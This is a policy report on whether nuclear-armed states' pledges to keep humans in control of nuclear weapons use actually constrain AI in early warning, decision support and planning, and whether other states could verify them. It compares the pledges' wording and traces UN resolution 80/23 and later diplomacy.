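# Pledges to Keep Humans in Control of Nuclear Weapons Use: What They Constrain and Whether They Can Be Verified

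## How a nuclear launch decision is made and where AI can enter

Most nuclear-armed states have said publicly that humans will keep control over the use of their nuclear weapons, whatever artificial intelligence (AI) their armed forces adopt. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects such statements from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States, India and Pakistan. This report uses "human-control pledge" for all of them, though their wording varies considerably.

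A leader deciding on a nuclear strike relies on work that other people and machines have already done. Satellites and radars have detected a possible attack, computers have predicted where the warheads will land, officers have judged whether the warning is real, and planners have written the options. AI could take over much of that work while a human still gives the order. What a pledge rules out, and whether a rival state could ever check it, therefore depends on the systems and procedures surrounding the decision, which are best documented for the United States.

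### The command system

Its name is nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe it as the people, equipment and systems that let the president make nuclear decisions that are both informed and executable. The Pentagon divides the work into five functions:

- Situation monitoring: collecting and assessing information on friendly and enemy forces, from sensor data and commanders' reports to classified intelligence and open sources.
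- Planning: writing and revising plans for the use of nuclear weapons.
- Decision-making: the assessment, review and consultation that take place when leaders consider using or moving the weapons.
- Force direction: carrying out decisions to execute or terminate an operation or to disable weapons, and preventing unauthorised use.
- Force management: assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the forces.

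Much of this work happens before any leader makes a decision, and this earlier work is usually called "upstream". It has four parts. Early warning detects and assesses possible missile attacks. Intelligence fusion combines reports from many sensors and sources into one picture. Decision support is software that summarises the situation, predicts outcomes or ranks options for the person who decides. The fourth part is planning, described above.

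NC3 grew over decades out of separate programmes and was never designed as a single system. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that it comprises 250 ground, space and airborne systems. That count excludes what Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, calls a "staggering number" of ordinary military networks and sensors that feed into the nuclear enterprise or could do so. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, thinks AI is all but certain to enter those surrounding systems, whatever governments decide about NC3 itself.

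### Thirty minutes

In the United States only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. He may ask for advice, but neither the military nor Congress can overrule him, according to the Congressional Research Service's brief on launch authority. The hardest test of this arrangement is launch under attack. Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* describes it as the option to fire US intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after Russian missiles have taken off but before they destroy their targets, about half an hour later. The option exists because ICBMs sit in fixed silos whose locations an attacker knows. Bruce Blair, whose timetable appears below, calls this "launch on warning", while Hays's *On the Precipice* (2026) keeps "launch under attack" for a response that comes after the first detonations.

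*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives the fullest minute-by-minute account and assumes a Russian attack with ballistic missiles. The National Security Archive (2019) describes Blair as a former launch officer for Minuteman missiles, the American ICBMs, and as the most persistent and well-informed critic of launch on warning. He wanted that option abolished, and his timings are an insider's estimates, not official figures. The right-hand column, which shows where AI could be used, is not from Blair.

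| Minutes after Russian launch (Blair's estimates) | What happens | Where AI could sit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the missiles' hot plumes | Early warning |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in a threat to North America | Early warning, intelligence fusion |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call advisers into a conference | Communications |
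| 9–10 | A senior officer briefs the president on the threat, the options and their consequences | Decision support, planning |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight; computers update the predicted targets | Early warning, intelligence fusion |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates | Decision support |
| 17–17.5 | The president names an option and proves his identity with a code | Communications |
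| 18–20 | The Pentagon war room writes and transmits the launch order | Communications |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order, target and unlock the missiles, and send launch signals | Delivery |
| 22–27 | ICBMs leave their silos | Delivery |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to detonate | |

The satellites at the start of this sequence detect heat from the bright plume that a missile gives off only during its boost phase, which Blair puts at four to seven minutes. They send their data immediately to warning teams at several headquarters, including NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces. Radars in Alaska, Greenland and the United Kingdom detect the missiles later in their flight.

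An assessment system then collates the two streams under a rule that the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) calls "dual phenomenology". The rule requires two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, so that one kind of fault cannot by itself cause a false confirmation of an attack. Human analysts also guard against false alarms by interpreting the warning data and asking whether an attack would make sense given the international situation (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, 2019).

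On Blair's timetable, however, the president's briefing begins at minute 9 and radar reports arrive from minute 10 onward, so the second source comes in while the president is already deliberating. Hays, too, thinks satellite indications alone might be enough to wake the president. The confidence rating at minute 4, which starts the conference, therefore rests on one type of sensor and a few minutes of human judgment.

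According to Hays, the process moves through set stages, with a first conference to assess the warning, a second to coordinate a response once the signs of attack become clearer, and a last one to oversee the transmission of orders. The secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other advisers are supposed to take part, but Blair writes that some fail to get on the line in time, both in exercises and in real incidents. Open sources disagree about who briefs the president. In the 2019 timeline, the commander of STRATCOM gives the briefing and makes a recommendation. In *Loose cannons* (Blair, 2020, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*), a Pentagon duty officer does so and STRATCOM only adds details.

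A military aide carries the "football", a satchel that reportedly holds a book of prepared war plans. The president can pick one of these plans or, if there is time, ask STRATCOM for an alternative. The briefing includes the expected consequences of each option, which Blair describes as mainly civilian casualties in Russia. These estimates come from earlier calculations, and the president has no time to inspect their assumptions.

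Analysts disagree about how long the president would have to decide. Blair's chart allows seven minutes. His earlier paper, *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018), gives six minutes or less in some high-threat situations, after a briefing that might last 30 seconds. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who estimate under ten minutes, and Lewis estimates "at best 2-3 minutes". All these estimates are for missiles launched from Russian territory. Missiles from submarines closer to the American coast could arrive in half the time, and Blair thought sea-launched cruise missiles might arrive without warning.

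After choosing an option, the president reads out a code from a card known as the "biscuit". This code only proves the president's identity; the military holds the codes that authorise a launch. The war room then sends an order about half the length of a tweet, containing the chosen option, the launch time, the unlock codes and a further code that crews compare with one in their own safe. At least two people have to confirm and act. Even so, Blair estimated that a Minuteman crew could finish its checklist in a little over a minute, and that as many as 400 missiles, which cannot be recalled, could be in the air within five minutes of the order. On his timeline, submarines would begin firing about ten minutes after the ICBMs, and bombers would reach their launch points after eight to twelve hours.

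Chambers and colleagues argue that officials would go back and forth between assessing the situation and working out responses, rather than moving straight from warning to launch as the process is usually pictured. They wrote for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre, at the request of Congress. In their account, a launch is possible at the end but is not the default. The president can always wait, and the United States would still have its submarines. Of the emergencies they studied, they judge a massive Russian strike on US nuclear forces to be the least likely but the most consequential.

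Blair would have answered that this describes the system only on paper. He wrote that in exercises the president was still pressed to authorise retaliation at once, which insiders call "jamming", and that everyone down the chain expects him to say yes. The two accounts differ more over pressure and habit than over the system's components. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because the best evidence would be records of exercises, which they don't have. The disagreement may matter less for the pledges than it seems. If Blair is right, the president has no time to question what the machines have produced. He has longer on Chambers and colleagues' account, but each new round of assessment and option-writing uses the same software again.

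### Who can give the order

Even in the United States, authority to launch has not always rested with one person. According to Blair, presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan predelegated it, meaning that senior commanders could launch after a confirmed enemy nuclear strike if communications failed or the top leaders were incapacitated. President Clinton and his defense secretary, William Perry, quietly rolled this back around 1993. Blair learned of the change from retired generals, and Perry confirmed it to him.

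Each British prime minister writes "letters of last resort" to the captains of the Trident missile submarines, with instructions in case all communications are lost. Hays finds no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automated system for ordering retaliation if the country's leadership had been destroyed. For India and Pakistan, the reference article *Nuclear command and control* names a Nuclear Command Authority and a National Command Authority, respectively, but doesn't identify who within each makes the final decision.

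All of these arrangements, except possibly Perimeter, keep a human in charge in some sense, but that human may be a general, or a prime minister who wrote a letter two years earlier.

### Three kinds of automation

Computers have been part of nuclear warning almost from the beginning. In the 1950s the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE) linked air-defence centres through one of the first computer networks, so operators could direct interceptors and anti-aircraft missiles against Soviet bombers. This older automation is rule-based, meaning that engineers write down conditions in advance (if a signal of a given strength appears on a given path, raise an alert) and the program applies them. It can fail badly, as Cold War false alarms showed, but an engineer can usually find the faulty rule or chip afterwards.

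In machine learning, engineers supply examples, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its outputs fit them. Nobody writes a rule for telling a missile launcher from a lorry in a satellite photograph; the learned rule is spread across millions of numerical settings. Such a program can recognise patterns that no one could have specified by hand. It can also go wrong on inputs unlike its examples, and there are no real examples of a nuclear missile attack to train it on.

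Large language models are machine-learning systems trained on enormous amounts of text. They can summarise intelligence reports or draft a set of options in fluent prose. In September 2025, Shanahan judged them too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions, though he also described the technology as improving rapidly. He worried even more about AI agents, which are programs that take actions across several networks with little supervision.

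The distinction between a list of rules and a trained model matters in practice because the United States certifies its nuclear command systems. Hays describes certification as a formal process to ensure that a system will perform exactly as intended, even under attack. That standard is reasonable for a list of rules but much harder for a trained model to meet. Hays says that AI-enhanced and partly commercial satellite networks are already straining the old idea of certifying a closed system.

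### Where AI would sit

Early warning is the most obvious place for AI to enter. Early-warning software already has to tell real launches from decoys, atmospheric effects and false signals planted by hackers. Hays expects AI to combine readings from American and allied radars and satellites and to decide from moment to moment which sensor should track what. He thinks this could reduce false alarms and leave more time for the conference by making the warning clearer sooner. No test results support these hopes for future systems, and he also warns that enemies could poison the training data.

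Intelligence fusion draws on a much wider range of sources. The Pentagon's Project Maven, set up in 2017, uses machine learning to analyse images. It is not part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), but its findings could influence a nuclear assessment. Shanahan is particularly concerned that the people making nuclear decisions may not know that AI has shaped the information they receive.

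The existing equipment for decision support is basic. In 2019, Chambers and colleagues found that in the most urgent situations a president would probably receive the assessment by voice or video call, without visual models like those available for a hurricane. A decision-support tool was then under development. They do not describe it as an AI system, but AI could serve the same role. AI could also be used in planning. STRATCOM already adapts prepared options to a crisis as it unfolds, and a language model could draft or compare those options faster than staff can.

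AI has less room to enter after the president decides. The design of the satellites that will carry future launch orders allows for AI, which might reroute messages around jamming or flag anomalies. At the delivery end, Hays suggests, AI could help check that an order is authentic and monitor the state of the weapons, including the electronic locks that keep most of them from arming without a valid code.

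In 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state, including the United States, intended to put AI directly into NC3 or formal decision procedures. But in March of that year General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told the Senate that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", a remark Shanahan himself quotes. Cotton also spoke of opportunities to bring AI into the nuclear systems architecture. The two accounts are consistent only if "directly" is read narrowly, to mean something like AI that issues or authorises orders. If it also covers the upstream work, STRATCOM had already announced the intention.

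### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of human control over nuclear weapons borrow three phrases from the debate over autonomous weapons. Under the definition the US Defense Department adopted in 2012, a human is "in the loop" when the weapon system requires "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets". A human "on the loop" supervises a system that selects and attacks targets by itself, and can stop it. When the human is "out of the loop", the system selects and attacks targets without human authorization or supervision.

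If the human does nothing, whether from doubt or because the communication link has failed, the attack goes ahead when the human is on the loop but not when the human is in the loop.

By the 2012 definition, the American launch sequence has humans in the loop because the president selects an option, the war room transmits the order, and the crews turn keys. But the definition concerns engaging targets, so it doesn't cover a program that discards a radar return as noise or puts one strike option at the top of a list. Several governments have since extended the phrase to include informing nuclear decisions, without agreeing on what it then requires. The Arms Control Association notes that there are no agreed definitions or limits for AI tools in nuclear operations.

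### Saying, reassuring and proving

In arms control, verification means gathering evidence good enough for one state to judge whether another is keeping a commitment. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a briefing or a hotline, that lowers suspicion without proving compliance.

Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons are a form of declaratory policy, which is what a state says publicly about when and how it would use those weapons, as distinct from what it is able to do. The United States has never pledged not to use them first, and deliberately keeps its intentions ambiguous. Declared policy can also differ from practice. Blair recalls that official American doctrine during the Cold War was to absorb an attack and then retaliate. General Lee Butler, who had commanded the strategic forces, later said that the military never accepted this at the operational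 level and built a system that pushed the president to launch before the first warhead landed.

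## What the nuclear-armed states have promised

Most human-control pledges are a single sentence in a document about something else. No treaty contains one. Governments have made them in defence strategies, conference papers, summit read-outs and speeches, and the US Congress has put a version into law. None of these texts gives other states the right to inspect anything or demand an explanation. A government's commitment therefore depends on a few words and on how easily it can change them.

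### From authorising to informing

The earliest text is only a recommendation. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to advise the government, proposed that key states affirm a common policy that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". It also wanted the United States to hold separate talks with Russia and China about AI's effect on crisis stability.

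The proposal was non-binding and modest, since the only step it reserved for humans was the president's authorisation, which takes half a minute on Blair's timetable. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, quotes the commission's forecast that AI would "help automate some of the intermediate stages of the decision process" between a sensor and a weapon, in both nuclear and conventional operations. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, was speaking to a conference of Nobel laureates in July 2026.

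Britain made the earliest national pledge that the Arms Control Association lists. In its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022, the government promised to maintain "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times and encouraged other nuclear powers to make similar commitments. The pledge applies "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", so it leaves room for such use. The word "political" suggests control by ministers rather than officers or operators. The pledge does not specify which steps ministers must take themselves, and they can replace the strategy when they like.

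Two months later Britain, France and the United States agreed on more specific wording in a joint working paper for the 2022 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises those three, Russia and China as nuclear-weapon states. They promised to "maintain human control and involvement" for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign ..." about nuclear use. Executing a decision includes steps such as transmitting the order. Because the pledge also covers informing the decision, it extends, unlike the commission's formula, to early warning, intelligence fusion and decision support. How much of that work it covers is unclear, because the pledge does not define which actions are critical.

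The three governments committed to less than the wording might suggest. They called the decisions "sovereign", which leaves each state free to settle who makes them. In the fuller version that Kimball quotes, they also called the commitment "consistent with long-standing policy", so by their own account they were describing what they already did. A working paper commits only the governments that submit it, not the other members of the treaty.

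The Biden administration made the idea national policy in its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022. The review promised a human "in the loop", whereas the joint paper referred to human control and involvement. The promise covered "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to begin or end nuclear use. The new phrase sounds stricter, since a person can be "involved" without having to authorise anything. But it also applies to actions that inform decisions, such as satellite readings, which nobody authorises in the way that an operator authorises an attack. A posture review also states only one administration's policy, and the next administration can rewrite it.

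### A clause dropped and restored

In 2023 the US State Department tried to extend the 2022 formula to other countries through a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary guidelines for states to endorse. The first draft included the formula almost word for word, with "should" in place of "will", but the published version has no such clause. Kimball notes the deletion but doesn't explain it. A state can now endorse the declaration without taking any position on AI and nuclear weapons. Kimball adds that diplomatic efforts to advance the guidelines have stalled under the second Trump administration.

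The formula appeared again in 2024 in the Blueprint for Action, the outcome document of a Seoul summit in the REAIM series on responsible military AI. States that endorsed it agreed that it was "especially crucial" to keep human control and involvement for the same set of actions. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan all did so. This went considerably further than Pakistan's own statements, which concern only decisions to use the weapons. The Blueprint is not quite a pledge, because it describes human control as crucial without committing states to keep it, and endorsing it creates no legal duty. Kimball thinks the REAIM agenda, which runs from AI safety to autonomous weapons, is too wide to deal properly with nuclear operations, and he finds American, Russian and Chinese support lacking.

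In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework for the use of AI in national security. Among other prohibitions, it barred agencies from using AI to remove a human in the loop from actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The 2022 posture review had made substantially the same commitment, but as a promise to the world rather than an order to agencies. Because the framework is an instruction within the executive branch, a later president can withdraw it without asking Congress.

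The following month President Biden met President Xi Jinping, and the two "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The wording comes from read-outs of the meeting rather than a signed agreement. It doesn't mention informing or executing the decision, so it was narrower than existing US policy. It was China's first commitment of any kind on the Arms Control Association's list.

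In section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions in execution" of the president's decisions on nuclear use. This means somebody has to act, such as by turning a key, and merely failing to object would not be enough. It is the only national pledge written into statute, and a president cannot remove it alone. However, it is only a statement of policy, and it uses the word "should." The requirement also applies only after the president has decided, so it does not cover software that shaped the decision.

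### China, Russia, India and Pakistan

China has since issued its own wording, in a November 2025 white paper on arms control. The government called it essential that "human beings take the ultimate responsibility" and wanted "all relevant weapons systems" to be "under human control to prevent unauthorized actions". The wording does not mention nuclear weapons, and "relevant" leaves Beijing to decide which systems are included. It goes further than the Biden–Xi statement in one respect, because a weapons system can be under human control at all times, not just at the moment of decision. But it may not cover early-warning networks, which are not weapons in the ordinary sense. Its stated purpose is to prevent unauthorised actions, and a launch order based on a false warning could be fully authorised.

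Russia at first spoke about human control in general terms, without referring specifically to nuclear weapons. In its response to a General Assembly resolution on military AI, it described human control over weapons that use AI as "an important constraint" but opposed using terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements. It also said that the human decision-maker bears responsibility for the use of force.

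Pakistan responded to the same resolution using the term that Russia rejects. It noted that some states had committed themselves to "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions", called this "a principle Pakistan supports", and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. Pakistan did not explicitly say that its own weapons would stay under human control, though it is hard to see how it could support the principle and exempt itself.

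India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, was more direct in February 2026, when he told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". In October the Indian parliamentarian Manish Tewari told the UN debate on disarmament that India espoused the principle that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Misri's "decisions" could cover moving the weapons or raising their alert level, while Tewari spoke only of the decision to use them and said "should" rather than "will". Speeches by different people eight months apart are weak evidence of a change in policy, but anyone who wants to hold India to a specific wording has to choose between them.

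The Arms Control Association lists no pledge from North Korea or Israel. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it could hardly make a public promise about who controls them. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces provides for an automatic and immediate strike if an attack endangers the command system. The law does not specify whether a machine or an officer would start that strike.

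### The 2026 national reports

Before the 2026 NPT review conference, member states submitted national reports on how they were carrying out the treaty. At least three of the nuclear powers addressed human control in theirs.

France referred back to the 2022 joint paper under a heading on control over nuclear weapons and the decision to use them, so it still holds itself to the widest formula. Russia made a statement specifically about nuclear weapons, its first on the association's list. It reported that it ensures "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the highest military and political leaders. Kimball also quotes Russia as calling this approach "an immutable constant" amid technological progress. "The field of nuclear weapons" is a very broad phrase, but Russia named no action that a human must perform. Like the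 three Western governments in 2022, Russia was describing existing practice rather than accepting a new limit.

In the 2022 posture review, the United States promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. In the American report of May 2026, the Trump administration dropped the words "all actions critical to" and promised a human in the loop for "informing and executing" those decisions "in all cases".

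The Arms Control Association presents the new sentence as a reaffirmation of the old policy, and it may be only that. An editor might well have produced it by shortening a long sentence. The promise is arguably broader now, because the word "critical" limited the old one. Under the old text, a government could have justified automating a step by calling it uncritical, and the new text removes that option.

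The narrower reading is more natural, though. The 2022 wording applied to actions, so in principle one could list the steps that inform the president and check whether a human was in the loop for each critical one. The 2026 wording applies to informing as a whole. Suppose software fused the sensor data, wrote the threat assessment and ranked the options, and an officer then read the results to the president. A human would be in the loop for informing the decision, but not necessarily for the actions that mattered most. The phrase "in all cases" does not rule this out, because it most plausibly refers to each occasion on which the president might decide, not to each step within one occasion.

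The difference matters somewhat in practice because this work is already under way. Kimball quotes the commander of US Strategic Command, Richard Correll, who told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and helped interpret "vast data streams". Correll was not describing the nuclear decision process in particular, and no public evidence shows that the administration changed the sentence to allow such tools. But the United States had the most demanding national wording of any nuclear power, and it has dropped the part that a critic could have applied step by step.

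### Comparing the texts

The table groups the texts by what humans are supposed to control.

| Object of control | Who and when | Operative words | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | US AI commission, 2021 | "only human beings can authorize" | Advice to the US government |
| The decision to use | Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Summit read-outs |
| The decision to use | Pakistan, response to the UN | "nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Support for a principle |
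| The decision to use | India, October 2026 | "should be taken by humans" | Speech at the UN |
| Informing and executing | US, UK and France, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" | Joint working paper; France cited it again in 2026 |
| Informing and executing | US, October 2022 | The same actions, with a human "in the loop" | Posture review |
| Informing and executing | Seoul Blueprint, 2024 | The joint paper's formula, as "especially crucial" | Voluntary; US, UK, France and Pakistan endorsed it |
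| Informing and executing | US, October 2024 | Ban on removing the human in the loop | Instruction to US agencies |
| Informing and executing | US, May 2026 | "informing and executing", "in all cases" | National report |
| Execution | US Congress, fiscal year 2025 | "positive human actions in execution" | Statement of policy in statute |
| Nuclear weapons in general | UK, June 2022 | "human political control" | Defence strategy |
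| Nuclear weapons in general | India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Speech in Geneva |
| Nuclear weapons in general | Russia, 2026 | "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | National report |
| Weapons systems | China, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems" | White paper |

The texts with the widest scope have weaker legal standing than the act of Congress, which is the only one that is law. The act's human-control principle covers only the execution of a decision to use nuclear weapons. The formula that covers the most of the work leading up to a decision first appeared in a conference paper, and the United States has since loosened its version.

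The nuclear powers also disagree about what humans must control. China and Russia have not accepted the word "informing" in any of these statements. The United States and China have jointly affirmed only that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pakistan's own statement and India's latest one say roughly the same, and this is probably the wording that every declared nuclear power except North Korea could sign. Its scope would still be unclear, because "decision" can mean the half-minute in which a president decides or the half-hour around it.

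The verbs differ too. Britain, France and the United States wrote in 2022 that they "will maintain" control, which is a promise about the future. Russia used the present tense, saying it "ensures" control. Biden and Xi affirmed a need, Congress said what should not happen, and Pakistan supports a principle. The choice of verb matters more here than in ordinary diplomacy, where it might only reflect house style, because these statements have no treaty article or agreed definition behind them.

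### Resolution 80/23

In 2025, states without nuclear weapons tried to turn these separate statements into a general demand. Mexico proposed a draft resolution, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, a bulletin on the General Assembly committee that handles disarmament. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico sponsored the draft, which the UN library lists as *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (United Nations, 2025). The committee approved it on 6 November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) calls this the Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of AI in nuclear command.

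The full Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23 on 1 December, by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents, six of which have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, North Korea and Israel. The other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. Pakistan, India and China abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

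The operative text is short. In the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the Assembly:

- demands "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, with or without AI, until the weapons themselves are eliminated;
- urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to inform relevant forums, voluntarily and without prejudice to national security, of how they carry this out;
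- stresses the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures;
- puts the subject on the provisional agenda of its next session, in autumn 2026.

"Demands" is strong language, but the resolution is not legally binding. In the preamble, the Assembly cites the Biden–Xi statement and the wording of the 2022 joint paper, though it credits that wording only to France and Britain and omits the United States, which co-wrote the paper. France, Britain and the United States voted against the resolution and China abstained, even though the text approvingly quoted commitments that all four had made.

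Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, summarise the reasons governments gave. Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the matter before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. France, Britain and the United States objected that the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command systems. China's reasoning, they write, was similar to that of the other nuclear powers. Pakistan complained that the resolution neglected risks outside command and control and overlooked differences in how nuclear states manage these systems and what they disclose about them.

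The Western objection is accurate, but it does not fully explain a vote against. The Assembly mentions benefits of AI only for disarmament, where it might help with verification and transparency, and says nothing about clearer warning or fewer false alarms. A government that believed in those benefits could still have voted for human control and explained its reservation afterwards.

A better explanation is that the Assembly asked for much more than the states had offered. Their pledges cover decisions, or actions critical to decisions, while the resolution covers entire command systems, without a qualifier such as "critical". It also calls on governments to put their policies into practice and tell others how, which none of the pledges promises to do. Mennesson and Harjani infer from the votes that the nuclear powers feared even a non-binding text would create expectations about their conduct.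 That fits the pattern, but the governments did not say so themselves.

The US vote has a further explanation. On the same day, the Assembly voted 167 to 5 for a broader resolution on military AI. The United States voted against it, though it had supported a similar text in 2024. Klare reports that the US delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". An administration with that view would probably have opposed any UN text on nuclear AI. That view does not explain the French and British votes. Neither country opposed or abstained on the broader resolution, so they objected to the nuclear text specifically.

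Russia's procedural argument would be stronger if the talks Russia wanted had followed, but in July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to implement the human-in-the-loop principle. Russia and India published nuclear-specific statements in the months after the vote, which is roughly what the Assembly had urged. However, there is no sign that the resolution led to either statement, and Russia's came in a report it would have issued anyway because of the NPT calendar.

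The subject returned to the UN in autumn 2026. Tewari, speaking for India in the disarmament debate on 19 October, acknowledged that AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions". The full Assembly voted on its disarmament texts on 1 December in 2025, so any successor to resolution 80/23 would reach it around the same date in 2026.

### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November 2026 Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* relayed a South China Morning Post report that the three countries were seeking an agreement to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. It would have been Russia's first joint text with the other two on the subject. Pravda.Ru is a weak source, and the published outcome contains no such agreement.

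Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text, which has four points. In the first three, the leaders commit to reforming the United Nations, plan to increase supplies of refined petroleum, and object to what they regard as overreach by the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, they reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and announce a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The declaration does not mention AI or human control.

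Trump said that he and Xi had agreed guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), but he was speaking about AI in general. The leaders set no date for the nuclear dialogue, and Putin told reporters that nobody would have to comply with the declaration. The three presidents did not repeat the Biden–Xi sentence, although two of their governments had already accepted it.

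## What counts as the decision to use nuclear weapons

Governments that pledge to keep humans in control of "the decision to use nuclear weapons" rarely say how much that covers. The pledge might cover only the half-minute in which a president names a strike option and proves who he is. It might also cover the crews who launch the missiles, or everyone who has handled the warning since a satellite first detected heat.

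### Three readings

The phrase has three plausible readings:

- On the narrow reading, a human must authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Machines may do everything else.
- On the middle reading, a human must authorise the use and humans must also carry it out. They transmit the order, check that it is authentic and launch the weapons.
- On the wide reading, humans must do all of that and also control every action critical to informing the decision, such as confirming a warning or drafting the options.

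An arrangement breaches the pledge under a given reading if any step that reading covers happens without a person doing or approving it. This test does not assess whether the person had the time and knowledge to refuse, which is a separate and equally important question.

The Pentagon's terminology leaves the meaning of "the decision" unsettled. Because the doctrine that Shanahan cites counts consultation as part of decision-making, an American officer could take the phrase to include the emergency conference when a diplomat means only the president's order.

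### Which words support which reading

The US AI commission wrote that only humans can "authorize" nuclear use, which supports only the narrow reading. The Biden–Xi sentence, Pakistan's statement and the one Manish Tewari made for India in October 2026 also fit that reading best, since all three mention only the decision to use the weapons.

The middle reading comes from Congress, which called for "positive human actions in execution" of the president's decisions. Pranay Vaddi, senior director for arms control at the National Security Council under President Biden, thinks this goes further than the posture review, the joint paper or the Biden–Xi statement. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former officials, he suggests that if a president delegated a decision to a commander in the field, the commander would have to be in the loop too. He is right about execution, where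 Congress left out the qualifier "critical". But Congress's principle doesn't cover informing the president, while the posture review and the joint paper do.

The wide reading comes from the 2022 joint paper. The 2022 posture review, the Seoul Blueprint and the Biden administration's instruction to agencies all use much the same wording. The American sentence of May 2026 still mentions informing but omits "all actions critical to". Its opening phrase, "In all cases", can hardly replace those words. The posture review's sentence, as Vaddi quotes it, opens the same way and also includes the words about actions, so the two phrases presumably meant different things.

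None of the readings neatly fits Britain's "human political control", Russia's "field of nuclear weapons", China's "all relevant weapons systems" or the "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" in India's statement of February 2026. Each phrase could be broad or narrow, depending on what the government chooses to include.

Even the wide reading is open to dispute, partly because no government has defined "critical". Under one test, an action is critical if the president couldn't decide without it. A good warning system then has hardly any critical parts, because it has several satellites and radars and can work without any one of them. A government could automate each of them in turn and truthfully call none of them critical. Under a stricter test, an action is critical if an error in it could plausibly change what the president does. The first confidence rating and the list of options are then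 critical. The stricter test fits the purpose of a pledge much better, but the texts don't require it.

"Informing" is even vaguer. Harvey (2019) writes in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* that the American command system must support the president through "the discovery, integration, and provision of accurate, tailored information". Discovery could begin with almost any sensor the armed forces own. The Pentagon is also joining its nuclear and conventional networks. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a strategy meant to link information from all the services and use AI to make sense of it. One of the strategy's five priorities is to bring in nuclear command, control and communications. Once the networks merge, it will be hard to tell whether a program that sorts radar tracks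 for an admiral is also informing the president.

The joint paper promises "involvement" as well as control. If involvement is the weaker of the two, a government might offer control over some actions and only involvement in others.

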